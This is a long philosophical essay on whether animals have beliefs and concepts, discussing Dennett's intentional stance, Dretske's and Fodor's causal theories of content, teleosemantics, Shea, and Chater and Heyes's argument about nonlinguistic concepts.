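If Stich is right that no English sentence exactly captures what Fido believes, Fido's state may have no content, or it may have a content that our words cannot express. A sketch of a face can be a good or bad likeness even though no verbal description matches exactly what it shows, and a dog's belief might be like that. Suppose someone moves the bone while Fido is asleep, and Fido later digs in the old place. He seems to have got something wrong, even if "bone" and "yard" are not quite the right words for it. If his state has no content, he has not got anything wrong, and the digging is just a habit that did not get him the bone this time.

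Stich does not always distinguish these possibilities. He says that if we deny that a belief has any content we can express, we also deny that it is true or false. This would follow only if a belief had to be expressible in one of our sentences to be true or false, and the sketch gives us some reason to doubt that.

Stich is nevertheless reluctant to conclude that animals have no beliefs. If a scientist in the distant future explained a theory so unlike anything we know that we could not say what she believed, it would still be absurd to deny that she believed it. And if having beliefs depended on resembling us, the category would be of no use to a science of behaviour. He concludes that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs, and ends by paraphrasing his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't."

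In *Why believe in contentless beliefs?*, Hutto (2013) takes the other option and argues that the most basic beliefs of people and animals have no content. Such a belief is an attitude towards a situation but does not represent the situation in a way that could be true or false.

Philosophers who think that animal thoughts have content need to explain why that content is so hard to put into words. Jacob Beck argues that the problem lies in how animal minds represent things. People and other animals share some basic capacities, such as a rough sense of number, that do not seem to work like sentences. Someone who glances at a flock of birds may have a definite impression of how many there are, but "forty" is too precise for it and "many" is too vague. In a passage that Starzak and Newen quote, Beck observes that we distort the content of such representations in ourselves when we put them into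 words. If this is why animal thoughts are hard to translate, the difficulty is not evidence that they lack content. Scientists may be able to describe them in another way, for instance with a graph of which quantities an animal can tell apart. But Beck's account explains only some cases, since the trouble with "bone" seems to come at least partly from how little Fido knows.

Starzak and Newen list Hans-Johann Glock among those who think that beliefs need not involve concepts. He defends the more modest claim that animals can have simple thoughts, of the kind that behaviour without words can express. A dog can show that it thinks the cat is in the oak by barking at that tree and not the maple, but nothing it does could show that it thinks cats were rarer a century ago. Simple thoughts also need a much smaller network of other beliefs. This is a plausible answer to Davidson, but it gives limited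 support to the claim that the dog has a concept of a cat, because it defends the dog's thoughts partly by making them depend less on concepts.

Starzak and Newen suggest that we can tell whether an animal has beliefs, before we know what they are, by looking at how flexibly it uses information. Some ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid, and anyone who knows that an ant has detected the smell can predict what it will do. In contrast, the same belief can lead to different actions. Someone who believes that the sun is shining may go to the beach to get a tan or stay at home to avoid skin cancer. Ruhr University Bochum's press release on this work, *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020), gives the example of an animal that can respond to the information that food is available by either eating the food or hiding it. An animal that uses information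 in many such ways has something like beliefs, even if we can describe them only roughly. But passing this test would not show that any of a pigeon's beliefs were about trees.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Interpretationism does not by itself favour creatures that talk. Roskies notes that Davidson would readily interpret a person who stayed silent, and animals also do many things that can be explained by beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett concluded that animals without language can have beliefs and desires, which Davidson resisted.

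In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett asks whether having a belief is like having a virus, which is an objective fact about what is inside a person, or like having style or talent, which seems to depend more on how others see the person. He wants to keep something of both views, and holds that beliefs are objective but can be found only by using a method of prediction he calls the intentional stance.

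To take the intentional stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will act to get what it wants. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and will protect its queen. Dennett calls anything we can successfully treat in this way an intentional system. In a passage quoted in Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), he adds that whether the treatment succeeds is a practical question, separate from whether the thing really has beliefs.

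On the developed theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, having beliefs is just being well predicted in this way. Beliefs are like centres of gravity, which are useful in calculations but which nobody would expect to find by taking an object apart. Dennett therefore needs no separate theory of content. Malcolm's dog has a belief about the cat because we predict the dog best by attributing one to it. Some philosophers have since argued for AI minds on similar grounds.

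Davidson thinks that successful prediction is not enough to show that something has thoughts. Someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles may find no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson says this observer would be justified but wrong. The missile moves as it does because its builders had that aim, and it can do far too little to count as a thinker. Critics of Dennett make the same complaint about thermostats and laptops. Roskies (2004), in *Enzo and Me*, rejects Dennett's account as too liberal to be useful to science.

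Dennett could reply that we can easily predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, because we only need to know the temperature at which it switches. But then whether something has beliefs depends on what else the observer knows. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* presents Dennett's own version of this difficulty. Martians who were good enough at physics could predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index from the movements of particles, without treating anyone as a believer, so we might seem to them no different from thermostats.

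Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They could predict exactly how a broker's fingers would move as he dialled a number to order some shares, but they would not see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. This is a good reason to think that beliefs are more than a convenience for observers with limited knowledge, but it does not settle how rich a pattern must be to count as belief. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) observes that philosophers usually hold either that beliefs exist or that they do not, and he looks for a position in between.

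### When two interpretations predict equally well

We can use predictions to choose between interpretations only if the interpretations lead to different predictions. Often a new test will separate them. If a dog ignores its bowl, it may think the bowl is empty or it may not be hungry, and we can find out which by offering it food by hand. Other interpretations are harder to separate. Suppose one interpreter says that Malcolm's dog wants to catch a cat and believes there is one up the oak. Another says that it wants to catch an undetached cat part, such as a leg still joined to the rest of the cat, and believes there is one of those up the oak. Wherever there is a whole cat there are also undetached cat parts, so with suitable adjustments elsewhere in their interpretations, the two interpreters can make all the same predictions.

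Giving the dog language would not entirely solve this problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that rival translations of a person's words can all fit everything that person says and does. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's account of how we interpret speakers cannot avoid a similar result. So if the existence of rival interpretations showed that a creature had no thoughts, it would show the same about people.

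An interpretationist can accept that when two interpretations are equally good, there is no further fact about which is right. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* calls Dennett's case for some indeterminacy unanswerable, but leaves open how much there is. We may be able to accept indeterminacy about whether a dog is thinking of cats or cat parts, since nobody studying dogs needs to choose. It is harder to accept when the interpretations differ on whether an animal has made a mistake.

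Interpreters are supposed to assume that a creature is rational and that most of its beliefs are true. For the system that signals for dogs and for the occasional fox at dusk, that assumption seems to favour "dog or fox at dusk", the interpretation on which it makes no mistakes. An interpreter can reject that interpretation if the system does enough other things. For example, an animal that plays with dogs and runs away from foxes might trot up to a fox at dusk, stop short and bolt. Mistaking the fox for a dog would explain both why it approached and why it fled. A rival interpreter can predict the same behaviour by attributing to the animal a special desire to approach foxes at dusk until they are close, but will need another special desire for every mistake of this kind. The simpler interpretation is better overall, and an interpreter can reach it from the animal's nonverbal behaviour alone.

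A system that does nothing except give one signal offers no such help. If its record of signals is all there is to interpret, a consistent interpretationist should say there is no fact about whether it was wrong about the fox. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact must appeal to something besides how well each interpretation predicts the system's behaviour, perhaps what normally causes the signal or how the system came to give it.

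## Correlation as content and the problem of error, 1981 to 2018

On a correlational theory, the meaning of an animal's internal signal depends on what the signal reliably covaries with or carries information about, not on how anyone interprets the animal. Dennis Stampe proposed a causal theory of this kind in 1977. Fred Dretske, his colleague at the University of Wisconsin, developed the best-known version in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Dretske wanted to explain minds in terms of information, so he needed a notion of information that did not already involve minds. Tracks in snow, for example, carry information about which animals have passed, even if nobody ever sees the tracks.

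### Information that cannot be false

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives this definition:

A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if the probability that s is F is 1 given r and k, but less than 1 given k alone.

Here k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if the probability that there is fuel, given the gauge's reading, is 1. The second clause excludes signals that add nothing, such as the gauge's reading for a driver who has just filled the tank. The probabilities must also reflect a lawful dependence, not a coincidence. A thermometer in one room carries no information about the temperature next door, even if both rooms are at 20°C, because it would give the same reading if the other room were colder.

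Dretske had several reasons for insisting on a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a dog (probability 0.91) and that it is brown (also 0.91), but not that it is a brown dog, because the probability of both could be below 0.9. Information could also get lost in copying. If one signal tracks a second with probability 0.91, and the second tracks an event with probability 0.91, the first may track the event with a probability of only about 0.83, although each link meets the threshold. Dretske also thought that information should be able to give us knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

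Dretske argues that real signals can meet this high standard because we always hold some background conditions fixed. The spring in a voltmeter might break, but we ignore that possibility when we read the voltage from the needle, just as we ignore the air in a refrigerator when we call it empty. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's work, objects that some errors have no identifiable cause that we could hold fixed. Scientists since the eighteenth century have accepted that such errors persist whatever they do to eliminate them. This is a serious problem for applying the definition to animals, whose senses are surely at least as noisy as a scientist's instruments.

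The definition also implies that a signal can't carry false information, because if the probability that s is F, given the signal, is 1, then s is F. Dretske accepts this and denies that false information is information. But thoughts can be false, so the content of a thought can't simply be the information it carries.

### Ninety-five dogs and ten foxes

Suppose a researcher can record an internal state of the system from the first section, which signals for dogs and for the occasional fox at dusk. The researcher presents 100 dogs and 100 foxes at dusk. The state fires for 95 of the dogs and 10 of the foxes, and never for anything else.

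| Possible content | Probability that the content is true, given that the state fires | Probability that the state fires, given that the content is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 95/105 = 0.905 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| Fox at dusk | 10/105 = 0.095 | 10/100 = 0.10 |
| Dog or fox at dusk | 105/105 = 1 | 105/200 = 0.525 |

On Dretske's definition, the state carries the information that a dog or a fox at dusk is present, but not that a dog is present, because the probability of a dog is only 0.905. If the state's content is the information it carries, it means "dog or fox at dusk", and all ten responses to foxes were correct. The five dogs the system missed make no difference, because the state did not fire on those occasions and so represented nothing.

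Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, shows that this problem is general. Whenever something other than a dog triggers the state, we can add it to the content, and the state will correlate better with the longer list than with "dog". A theory that always prefers the best correlation will therefore turn every mistake into a correct response to something on the list. This is the disjunction problem, and it extends beyond lookalikes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out that a person may also think of a dog because of a dose of LSD, an electrode in the brain or the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

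Lowering the standard to 0.9 would not help much. "Dog" would qualify, but so would "dog or fox at dusk", and we would still need a reason to prefer one to the other. The result would also depend on how many foxes live nearby. If there were 120 foxes at dusk instead of 100, the state would fire for about 12 of them, and the probability of a dog would fall to 95/107, or 0.89. The state would stop being about dogs even though nothing in the animal had changed.

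The last column of the table looks more promising. A dog triggers the state 95% of the time, which is far higher than the rate for foxes and higher than the rate for dogs and foxes combined. If a state is about whatever triggers it most dependably, this one means "dog" and the ten responses to foxes were mistakes. The number of foxes also no longer matters. If there were 2,000, they would cause 200 of the 295 firings, but each fox would still have only a 10% chance of triggering the state.

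Robert Rupert proposed a theory along these lines in 1999, and restricted it to natural kinds, such as biological species and chemical substances. Suppose the state fired for all 60 dogs in good light and for 35 of the 40 in poor light. Without the restriction to natural kinds, "dog in good light" would score 1, higher than "dog", so the system would count as wrong about the 35 dogs it detected in poor light. Rupert can exclude "dog in good light" because it is not a natural kind. But chairs and cars are not natural kinds either, and neither is a particular woman, so his theory does not cover what most of the pigeons in the photograph experiments had learned to recognise.

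### The dog, the light and the retina

When an animal sees a dog, light reflected from the dog forms a pattern on the animal's retina, and the pattern causes the state to fire. The state covaries with the dog, the light and the pattern, so a correlational theory has to explain why the state is about the dog rather than the light or the pattern. Philosophers call this the distality problem, or distance problem.

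Suppose the state fires when, and only when, a certain pattern appears on the retina, and that dogs produced this pattern 95 times and foxes 10 times. The pattern scores 1 in both columns of the table and beats "dog" in each. The rule that gave the right answer about foxes now implies that the state is about the pattern on the animal's own retina.

On Dretske's account, a signal can carry information about several links in a chain at once. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both. That seems right for information, but a thought about a dog is not usually also a thought about a retina.

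A rule that picks the most probable content, given that the state has fired, does not select "dog". Dogs look different from different angles, so no single pattern is always present. Suppose that a front view accounts for 60 of the firings and a side view for the other 45. Given that the state has fired, the probability of a dog is 0.905, which is higher than the probability of either pattern alone (0.57 and 0.43). But the probability of "front-view pattern or side-view pattern" is 1. The rule also prefers "dog or fox at dusk" to "dog", so it fails on the disjunction problem.

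Roche and Sober show that this trade-off is hard to escape. They examine eight rules that assign contents to perceptual beliefs using only causes and probabilities, and 240 combinations of those rules. Some can solve the disjunction problem and some can solve the distance problem, but none can solve both. Their tests are lenient, because a rule passes if it gives the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities. The result is a good reason to think that a theory of content needs something besides probabilities, though it does not cover every conceivable rule.

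Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, suggest that an account of content based on correlation might be missing how a state is used. They describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who at first reaches to the left for things on the right. This person's visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's, but we say that they misrepresent the scene because of how the person uses them.

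### Dretske's learning period

Dretske's own solution was to separate the information that a state happens to carry from the information that it has the function of carrying. Blue ink on a map means that there is water at that place, even if the mapmaker was mistaken, because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water. Dretske thinks that learning gives brain states similar functions. A child learns what birds are from examples and corrections, until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the structure has misrepresented the aeroplane, because it developed to carry information about birds. Likewise, if our system learned its signal from dogs in good light and was shown foxes only afterwards, its ten responses to foxes were mistakes.

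The proposal can also separate some properties that always occur together. All water contains oxygen, so every sample of water that a child sees carries the information that oxygen is present. Dretske denies that the child acquires a concept of oxygen from these samples, because she responds to the features that indicate water. We can check this by showing her rust, which contains oxygen but does not look like water. On Dretske's theory, transfer tests like those with the pigeons therefore show which information the learner has become sensitive to.

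Fodor objects that there is no clear point at which learning stops and mistakes become possible. The proposal also does not explain how an innate representation could be false. His main objection is that a fox appearing at dusk during training would presumably have triggered the state too, since foxes trigger it afterwards. So if we count possible cases as well as actual ones, training linked the state to dogs or foxes at dusk, and the disjunction problem returns.

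Dretske could say that a teacher would have corrected the response to the fox. Fodor replies that the content would then depend on what the teacher intended to teach, and a theory that explains content by someone's intentions does not explain where content comes from. This objection seems weaker when the correction doesn't come from a teacher. An animal that tries to play with a fox may get bitten, whatever anyone intends. But then the content depends partly on the consequences of responding to a thing, not only on what the state correlates with.

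To apply Dretske's theory to an animal, we would have to know what the animal learned from and what would have counted as an error during its training. Experimenters often know what laboratory pigeons learned from, but hardly anyone knows this for a wild bird. Even a complete training record can leave gaps, as in the Harvard experiments, where shrubs were missing.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

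Fodor's own theory, developed in 1987 and 1990, starts from a difference in how dogs and foxes trigger the state. Foxes trigger it only because they look like dogs, so if dogs stopped triggering it, foxes would too. But if foxes stopped triggering it, perhaps because the animal's night vision improved, dogs would still do so.

Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, sets out the conditions from Fodor's 1990 version. A mental symbol "X" means X if:

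1. It is a law that Xs cause "X"s.
2. Xs actually cause some "X"s.
3. If Ys that are not Xs actually cause "X"s because they are Ys, their doing so depends asymmetrically on Xs causing "X"s.
4. Things that are not Xs actually cause some "X"s.

These conditions are meant to be sufficient for meaning, not necessary. The dependence in the third condition must hold at a single time. Otherwise, salivation could count as meaning "food" in a dog that salivates at a bell only because food made it salivate earlier. Once the dog has learned to respond to the bell, it might keep doing so even if food no longer made it salivate.

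Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* explains the theory using possible worlds, or ways things might have been. Fodor's theory requires a possible world in which only dogs trigger the state, and this world must be more like ours than any world in which other things trigger it and dogs do not. One advantage of the theory is that it does not treat every unusual cause as a malfunction. Thinking about horses may lead someone to think about cows, and the second thought is about cows even though no cow caused it and nothing has gone wrong.

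The distance problem is harder for Fodor. Dogs trigger the state only by producing patterns on the retina, and those patterns would trigger it even if something other than a dog had produced them. The link with dogs therefore seems to depend on the link with the patterns, and not the other way round. Fodor replies that there is no definite set of patterns. Someone with enough background knowledge can tell from a smell, a noise or almost anything else that a cow is nearby. Fodor does not think that a simple symbol can refer to an endless list. Boghossian doubts this reply. The reply also seems more convincing for people than for a pigeon in a box, which may rely on a few visual features.

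Another objection is that it is unclear why the links should depend on one another. The state is presumably some activity in the brain, and an electrode could produce that activity whether or not dogs could. Saying that foxes trigger the state only because the animal takes them for dogs would explain the dependence by what the state means, but Fodor wanted to explain the meaning by the dependence. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* goes further and argues that the dependence does not usually exist, because part of the mechanism that links dogs to the symbol plays no role in linking other things to it. Removing that part would break the link with dogs and leave the others intact.

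On Fodor's theory, a researcher would have to find out what would still trigger the state if some of its other links were broken. One could train an animal to ignore foxes and check that it still responds to dogs. One could then train another to ignore dogs and see whether it also stops responding to foxes. Both results together would be some evidence that the state means "dog". But it would be hard to tell whether the training had broken the second animal's link with dogs in particular or had suppressed the whole response.

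### Teleosemantics and the frog

Another way to allow for mistakes is to say that only what triggers a state in normal conditions contributes to its content. Dusk is a bad time to look at animals, so on this view we can ignore the foxes. Fodor asks what makes some conditions normal and others not. The length of the mercury column in a thermometer depends on both the air temperature and the vacuum in the tube. We say that it represents the temperature, and that a good vacuum is a normal condition, because we know what thermometers are for. The size of a coin in someone's pocket depends on both the air temperature and the person's body temperature, but it is not for measuring anything, so nothing makes one of these what the size represents and the other a background condition.

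Proponents of teleosemantics look for purposes in nature that do not depend on anyone's intentions. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, and a diseased heart still has this function when it fails to perform it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories all derive the standards by which contents count as true or false from functions of this kind. A state misrepresents when it fails to do what evolution or learning selected it to do. The main difficulty is specifying exactly what a state was selected to do.

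The usual example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at small dark things moving past it. In the wild these are mostly flies and other insects, but the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. Has it made a mistake about the pellet?

In the theory Ruth Millikan first published in 1984, what a state represents depends on its consumers, the systems that use it. The state represents whatever had to be the case for its consumers to do their job in the way that led to their selection. Snapping helped a frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them, so the state that makes the frog snap means something like "food there now", and it is wrong when there is no food. Unlike a correlational theory, Millikan's allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers respond by diving. Even if nine slaps in ten were false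 alarms, a slap could still mean danger, because diving helped beavers when there was something to escape from.

Karen Neander, who set out her theory most fully in 2017, looks instead at the mechanism that produces the state. On her view, the state represents a thing if the mechanism has the function of producing the state in response to that thing. The frog's eye and brain respond to size, darkness and movement, but not to an insect's nutritional value, so the content is roughly "small dark moving thing". The frog therefore represents the pellet correctly, even though it doesn't get a meal. It would be mistaken if brain damage caused the same state in response to something large and pale. Neander answers the distance problem by saying that the mechanism responds to patterns on the retina as a means of responding to things outside, not the reverse.

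In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts Neander's theory with the view that a state represents what it has the function of covarying with, and argues that the two assign different contents. So even theorists who agree that content depends on functions can disagree about what a state represents.

Fodor argued in 1990 that evolution cannot settle such questions. In the frog's natural surroundings, almost anything small, dark and moving is an insect. Whether we describe the frog as snapping at insects or at small, dark, moving things, natural selection fits both descriptions equally well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says this objection played a leading role in convincing people that the whole project might fail, and adds that some of the most important objections still lack a satisfactory reply after some thirty years of attempts.

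Millikan and Neander have replied to a similar objection about rabbits. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make them freeze. The neurons also fire for anything that looks like a dog, so perhaps evolution selected them for detecting dog lookalikes. Millikan and Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits and mere lookalikes do not, so avoiding dogs explains why the rabbits survived. This is a good answer to the claim that selection cannot distinguish between things that occur together. But foxes eat rabbits too. If the explanation is that the rabbits avoided being eaten, the content may be "predator", in which case a rabbit that freezes when it sees a fox at dusk has made no mistake.

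The pigeon experiments raise the same difficulty, with learning in place of evolution. On an approach like Millikan's, the content of the bird's state is more likely to be "food here", and on one like Neander's, it is more likely to be some pattern of colour and shape. It is not obvious that the content is "tree" on either approach. To choose between them, we would need to know what the bird's visual system detects, how the rest of the bird uses the result, and which of these fixes the content. Further experiments could help answer the first two questions, but the third needs a theory of content.

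### Shea's account of success

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines the two approaches. Shea says a system has a "task function" if it reliably produces an outcome in varied circumstances, and does so because that outcome helped its ancestors to reproduce, helped it to survive or led it to learn the behaviour. On his account, an internal state represents the condition whose relation to that state most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

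Sometimes the relation is a correlation, which need not be perfect as long as the state changes the probability of the condition. Half of the 200 animals in the example were dogs. When the state fired, the probability of a dog rose from 0.5 to 0.905 and the probability of a fox fell from 0.5 to 0.095.

Suppose our system is an animal that approaches dogs to play, and that it learned to do so because dogs played with it. When it succeeds, it does so because the state fired and a dog was there. Saying that a dog or a fox was there explains its success less well, because foxes never played with it. The state therefore means "dog", and the ten responses to foxes were mistakes. The same reasoning helps with the distance problem. The pattern on the retina correlates perfectly with the state, but the animal got to play because a dog was in front of it. It would not have got to play if the same pattern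 had come from a picture.

In other cases the relation is a structural correspondence, in which the relations between a system's internal states match the relations between things in the world. Shea's main example is the rat's place cells, brain cells that each become active in a particular part of the rat's surroundings. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so the connections between the cells form a kind of map. Such correspondences are easy to find in almost anything, so this one counts as representation only if the rat uses it, for instance to plan a route. If someone blocks a passage and the cells for the places on either side still activate one another, the map is wrong about the passage, which explains why the rat heads towards a dead end.

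Shea's account requires less history than many forms of teleosemantics. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally creating an exact physical copy of a person. This Swampman has no evolutionary past, so a theory that bases content on evolution implies that nothing in its head is about anything. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain that Shea accepts this result for the moment when Swampman appears, but thinks its states would acquire content as it interacted with the world and learned from its successes and failures. Landau and Keren suggest that artificial systems might acquire content in a similar way.

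The account still leaves some content indeterminate. An animal that has played only with dogs might have succeeded because it found dogs, or because it found friendly furry animals, and both explanations may be equally good. In *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, an online discussion, the philosopher Frances Egan complains that neither informational nor teleological theories yield contents as precise as those we usually attribute to thoughts. Shea can accept that the contents of many simple states are less precise than our words for them. This seems reasonable, but then "dog" might be only the nearest English word for what the animal's state represents.

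Of these repairs, Shea's requires the most evidence about how the animal works now. We would have to know what its behaviour is organised to achieve, which internal states contribute to this and how the animal processes them. Pecks alone would not be enough, so a researcher would need to measure a pigeon's brain activity while it sorted slides, and then show that this activity's correlation with trees explained the pigeon's success better than its correlation with colours or food.

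### Content without a concept

Even if one of these theories is right about the frog, the frog may still not have a concept of food. Dretske points out that voltmeters, thermometers and radios also carry information, and he thinks we differ from them in what we do with it. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple, but also shows its size and colour and the bowl it is in. The sentence "That is an apple" leaves out those details. Dretske holds that a learner acquires a concept when it can leave out such details too, by turning many different experiences of apples into one type of internal state that guides a consistent response.

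He calls this process a version of stimulus generalisation, and compares it to a computer program that ignores the size and colour of a letter to recognise it as an "A". This condition is easy to satisfy. The toy pigeon with four weights and the spam filter both come close to meeting it, so anyone who denies that they have concepts needs to add something to Dretske's account.

The other theories leave more of this question open. Fodor assumes that symbols in the language of thought can combine somewhat as words do. His theory tries to explain what such a symbol means if an animal has one, but a state could satisfy his four conditions without being able to combine with anything. Neander and Shea don't set out to explain what makes a state a concept. Neander states her theory for non-conceptual states, as Collier notes, and Shea's book is mainly about states that contribute to a creature's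 behaviour but are not beliefs or conscious thoughts.

Suppose the state in the frog's brain means "food there now", as Millikan would say, and all it does is trigger the tongue. Then the frog cannot use it to remember where food was yesterday, to look for food when none is in sight or to register that a place has no food. If a concept is a component that a thinker can reuse in different thoughts, this state is not a concept, although it has content and can be wrong. To show that an animal has a concept of food, a researcher would need evidence that the animal uses the same component in its memories, expectations and searches, and can combine it with components that represent other things. Chater and Heyes rely on this difference between having content and having a concept when they argue that theories of content do not explain what a nonlinguistic concept would be.

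## The 1994 argument that nonlinguistic concepts have not been explained

Even if we knew exactly what a pigeon's internal state was about, we would still have to explain what makes that state a concept. In *Animal Concepts. Content and discontent*, the British psychologists Chater and Heyes (1994) looked for an answer in theories of human concepts and concluded that none provides one. They were thinking mainly of experiments from the 1970s and 1980s in which animals learned to sort pictures, such as the Harvard experiment with trees. One natural explanation of the results is that the animals use the same kind of mental structure as people. Psychologists had proposed that this structure was a definition, a set of stored examples or a prototype, which summarizes what members of a category tend to be like.

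Aguilera (2011), in *Conceptos Animales*, reconstructs their reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The claim that animals have concepts has a clear meaning only if some theory of concepts applies to creatures without language.
2. The available theories say that concepts are definitions, stored examples or prototypes.
3. The theory of definitions explains concepts by their relation to words.
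4. Without words, the theory of stored examples describes only stimulus generalisation, the spread of a learned response to similar things.
5. The theory of prototypes can do without words, but nobody could tell an animal's prototypes from stimulus generalisation.
6. Stimulus generalisation is not the same as having a concept.
7. The claim that animals have concepts therefore has no clear meaning.

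Chater and Heyes do not conclude that animals lack concepts. If nobody has said what it would be for a pigeon to have a concept, then "pigeons have no concepts" is as unclear as "pigeons have concepts". Wittgenstein's example of such a sentence is "it is five o'clock on the sun". We can't call this false, because nobody has said what would make it true, but astronomers could give it a meaning by inventing a system of solar time. Chater and Heyes's argument is also more modest than Davidson's view that no creature without language could have thoughts, since they claim only that the available theories don't explain what a nonlinguistic concept would be.

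### Definitions

On the definitional theory, a concept is a mental representation made up of the conditions that something must meet to fall under it. BACHELOR, for example, consists of UNMARRIED, ADULT and MALE. Aguilera says that Chater and Heyes take this theory to be about how the words of a natural language relate to a supposed human language of thought. They conclude that it does not extend to animals, which have no words.

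This seems hasty, because a list of conditions need not be a list of words. Psychologists have often studied definitions using categories that have no name. Hampton describes a 1961 experiment in which Roger Shepard and his colleagues made eight stimuli by combining three properties, each with two possible values. They divided the stimuli into two classes by various rules, some using one property and others combining two or more. An animal could learn some of these rules too.

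Chater and Heyes have a better reason for doubt. Suppose a pigeon learns to peck only at shapes that are both red and round. Its behaviour fits the definition RED AND ROUND, but that does not show that the pigeon represents the definition, which would require one component that stands for red and another that stands for round. The definitional theory explains how to build complex concepts from simpler ones, but not what it would be for a pigeon to have the simpler ones.

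### Stored examples

The exemplar theory holds that a concept is a set of memories of particular things. Aguilera's concept of a dog would consist of memories of dogs she has known, and she would count a new animal as a dog if it was similar enough to them. Some pigeons seem to do something like this, because they sorted new pictures of cars and chairs better the more pictures they had learned.

Chater and Heyes agree that stimulus generalisation is animal psychology's counterpart to stored examples. But they think a pigeon's memories of tree slides belong together because all of those slides led to the same response or reward, whereas a person's memories of dogs belong together because the person takes all of the remembered animals to be dogs.

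A shared response can't do everything a shared category does. Someone who takes Piru to be a dog can infer that Piru is a mammal and a living thing. The same person can also think of Piru as a pet, which groups the same memory differently. A shared response may also group the wrong things together. A pigeon that got food for pecking at trees, and also for pecking at a red light, would link both to the same response, but we would not say that it took them to be the same kind of thing. Animal psychologists usually offer stimulus generalisation as an alternative to saying that an animal has a concept, so they can hardly say that it is also what they mean by a concept.

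However, the exemplar theory does not obviously explain human concepts any better. On this theory, a person's memories of dogs belong together because the person takes them to be memories of dogs, which seems to presuppose the concept of a dog. The word "dog" may hold them together, in which case the theory does depend on language. But a nonverbal label might group an animal's memories in the same way. If a cat fled from dogs when it was outdoors, ignored them from behind a window and looked for one when it heard barking, no single response would explain why it grouped dogs together. The exemplar theory doesn't describe such a label, but Chater and Heyes have not shown that there couldn't be one.

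### Prototypes

According to prototype theory, which Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis developed in the 1970s, a concept represents the features that members of a category tend to have. Birds typically fly, sing, nest in trees and lay eggs. A sparrow does all of these things, and an ostrich has enough of the typical features to count as a bird.

Chater and Heyes accept that this theory does not depend on words. Researchers have tested both people and animals on categories of artificial patterns, and learning such a category does not require a word for it. In a 1968 study, for example, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made a prototype by scattering dots at random, then made the other members of the category by moving individual dots to neighbouring positions.

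But an animal's prototype looks just like stimulus generalisation. The toy pigeon described earlier finished its training with a weight for each of four features. We could call these weights a prototype of a tree and say that the bird counts anything with a high enough total as a tree. We could also say that each feature makes the bird more or less likely to peck, depending on how often it went with food. Both descriptions predict the same pecks, and calling the weights a prototype adds nothing to the explanation.

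Hampton distinguishes two ideas of a prototype that psychologists sometimes confuse. In the first, a category is a region around a central point in a space of similarities, which suits colours and patterns of dots. In the second, a prototype is a list of attributes. Hampton prefers the second for concepts such as FRUIT because it can hold more information. Tests on animals have mostly used the first, perceptual kind. The attributes that people list for everyday categories include "tastes sweet" and "used by people", so a creature that represented a category this way would already need other concepts.

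Even so, the fifth premise does not quite support the conclusion. The claim that a pigeon has a prototype is clear whether or not prototypes are different from stimulus generalisation. If they are different, the claim is clear even if we cannot test it, and if they are the same, we know it is true. Chater and Heyes would do better to say that a prototype of this simple kind is not enough for a concept in any creature, and that people's prototypes count as concepts because of what else people can do with them. But then the argument depends on what those other abilities are.

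### Accounts that do not depend on words

A behaviourist can reject the sixth premise, because behaviourists hold that having a concept is just having a pattern of responses. This gives the claim about pigeons a clear meaning. Chater and Heyes object that a notion of concepts that suits animals in this way does not also give people the concepts that match their words. For example, people have the concept TUESDAY, but Tuesdays do not look alike, and people do all sorts of things on them. The behaviourist could say that people respond alike to Tuesdays by calling them "Tuesday", but this makes the concept depend on language.

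Correlational theories of content apply to both people and pigeons, but they do not explain nonlinguistic concepts either. If one of them solved the disjunction problem, it could show that a state in the pigeon's brain was about trees, rather than about anything that is either a tree or celery. But that state might have content without being a concept, like the state that triggers the frog's tongue.

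### An argument about concepts or about theories

Aguilera complains that Chater and Heyes waver between two arguments. Sometimes they seem to say that the idea of a concept cannot be separated from the idea of language. To establish this, they would need a careful philosophical analysis of both ideas, which they do not give. At other times they seem to report the theories psychologists happen to have. But such a report could not show that animals lack concepts, or that nobody will ever produce a theory of concepts that covers animals.

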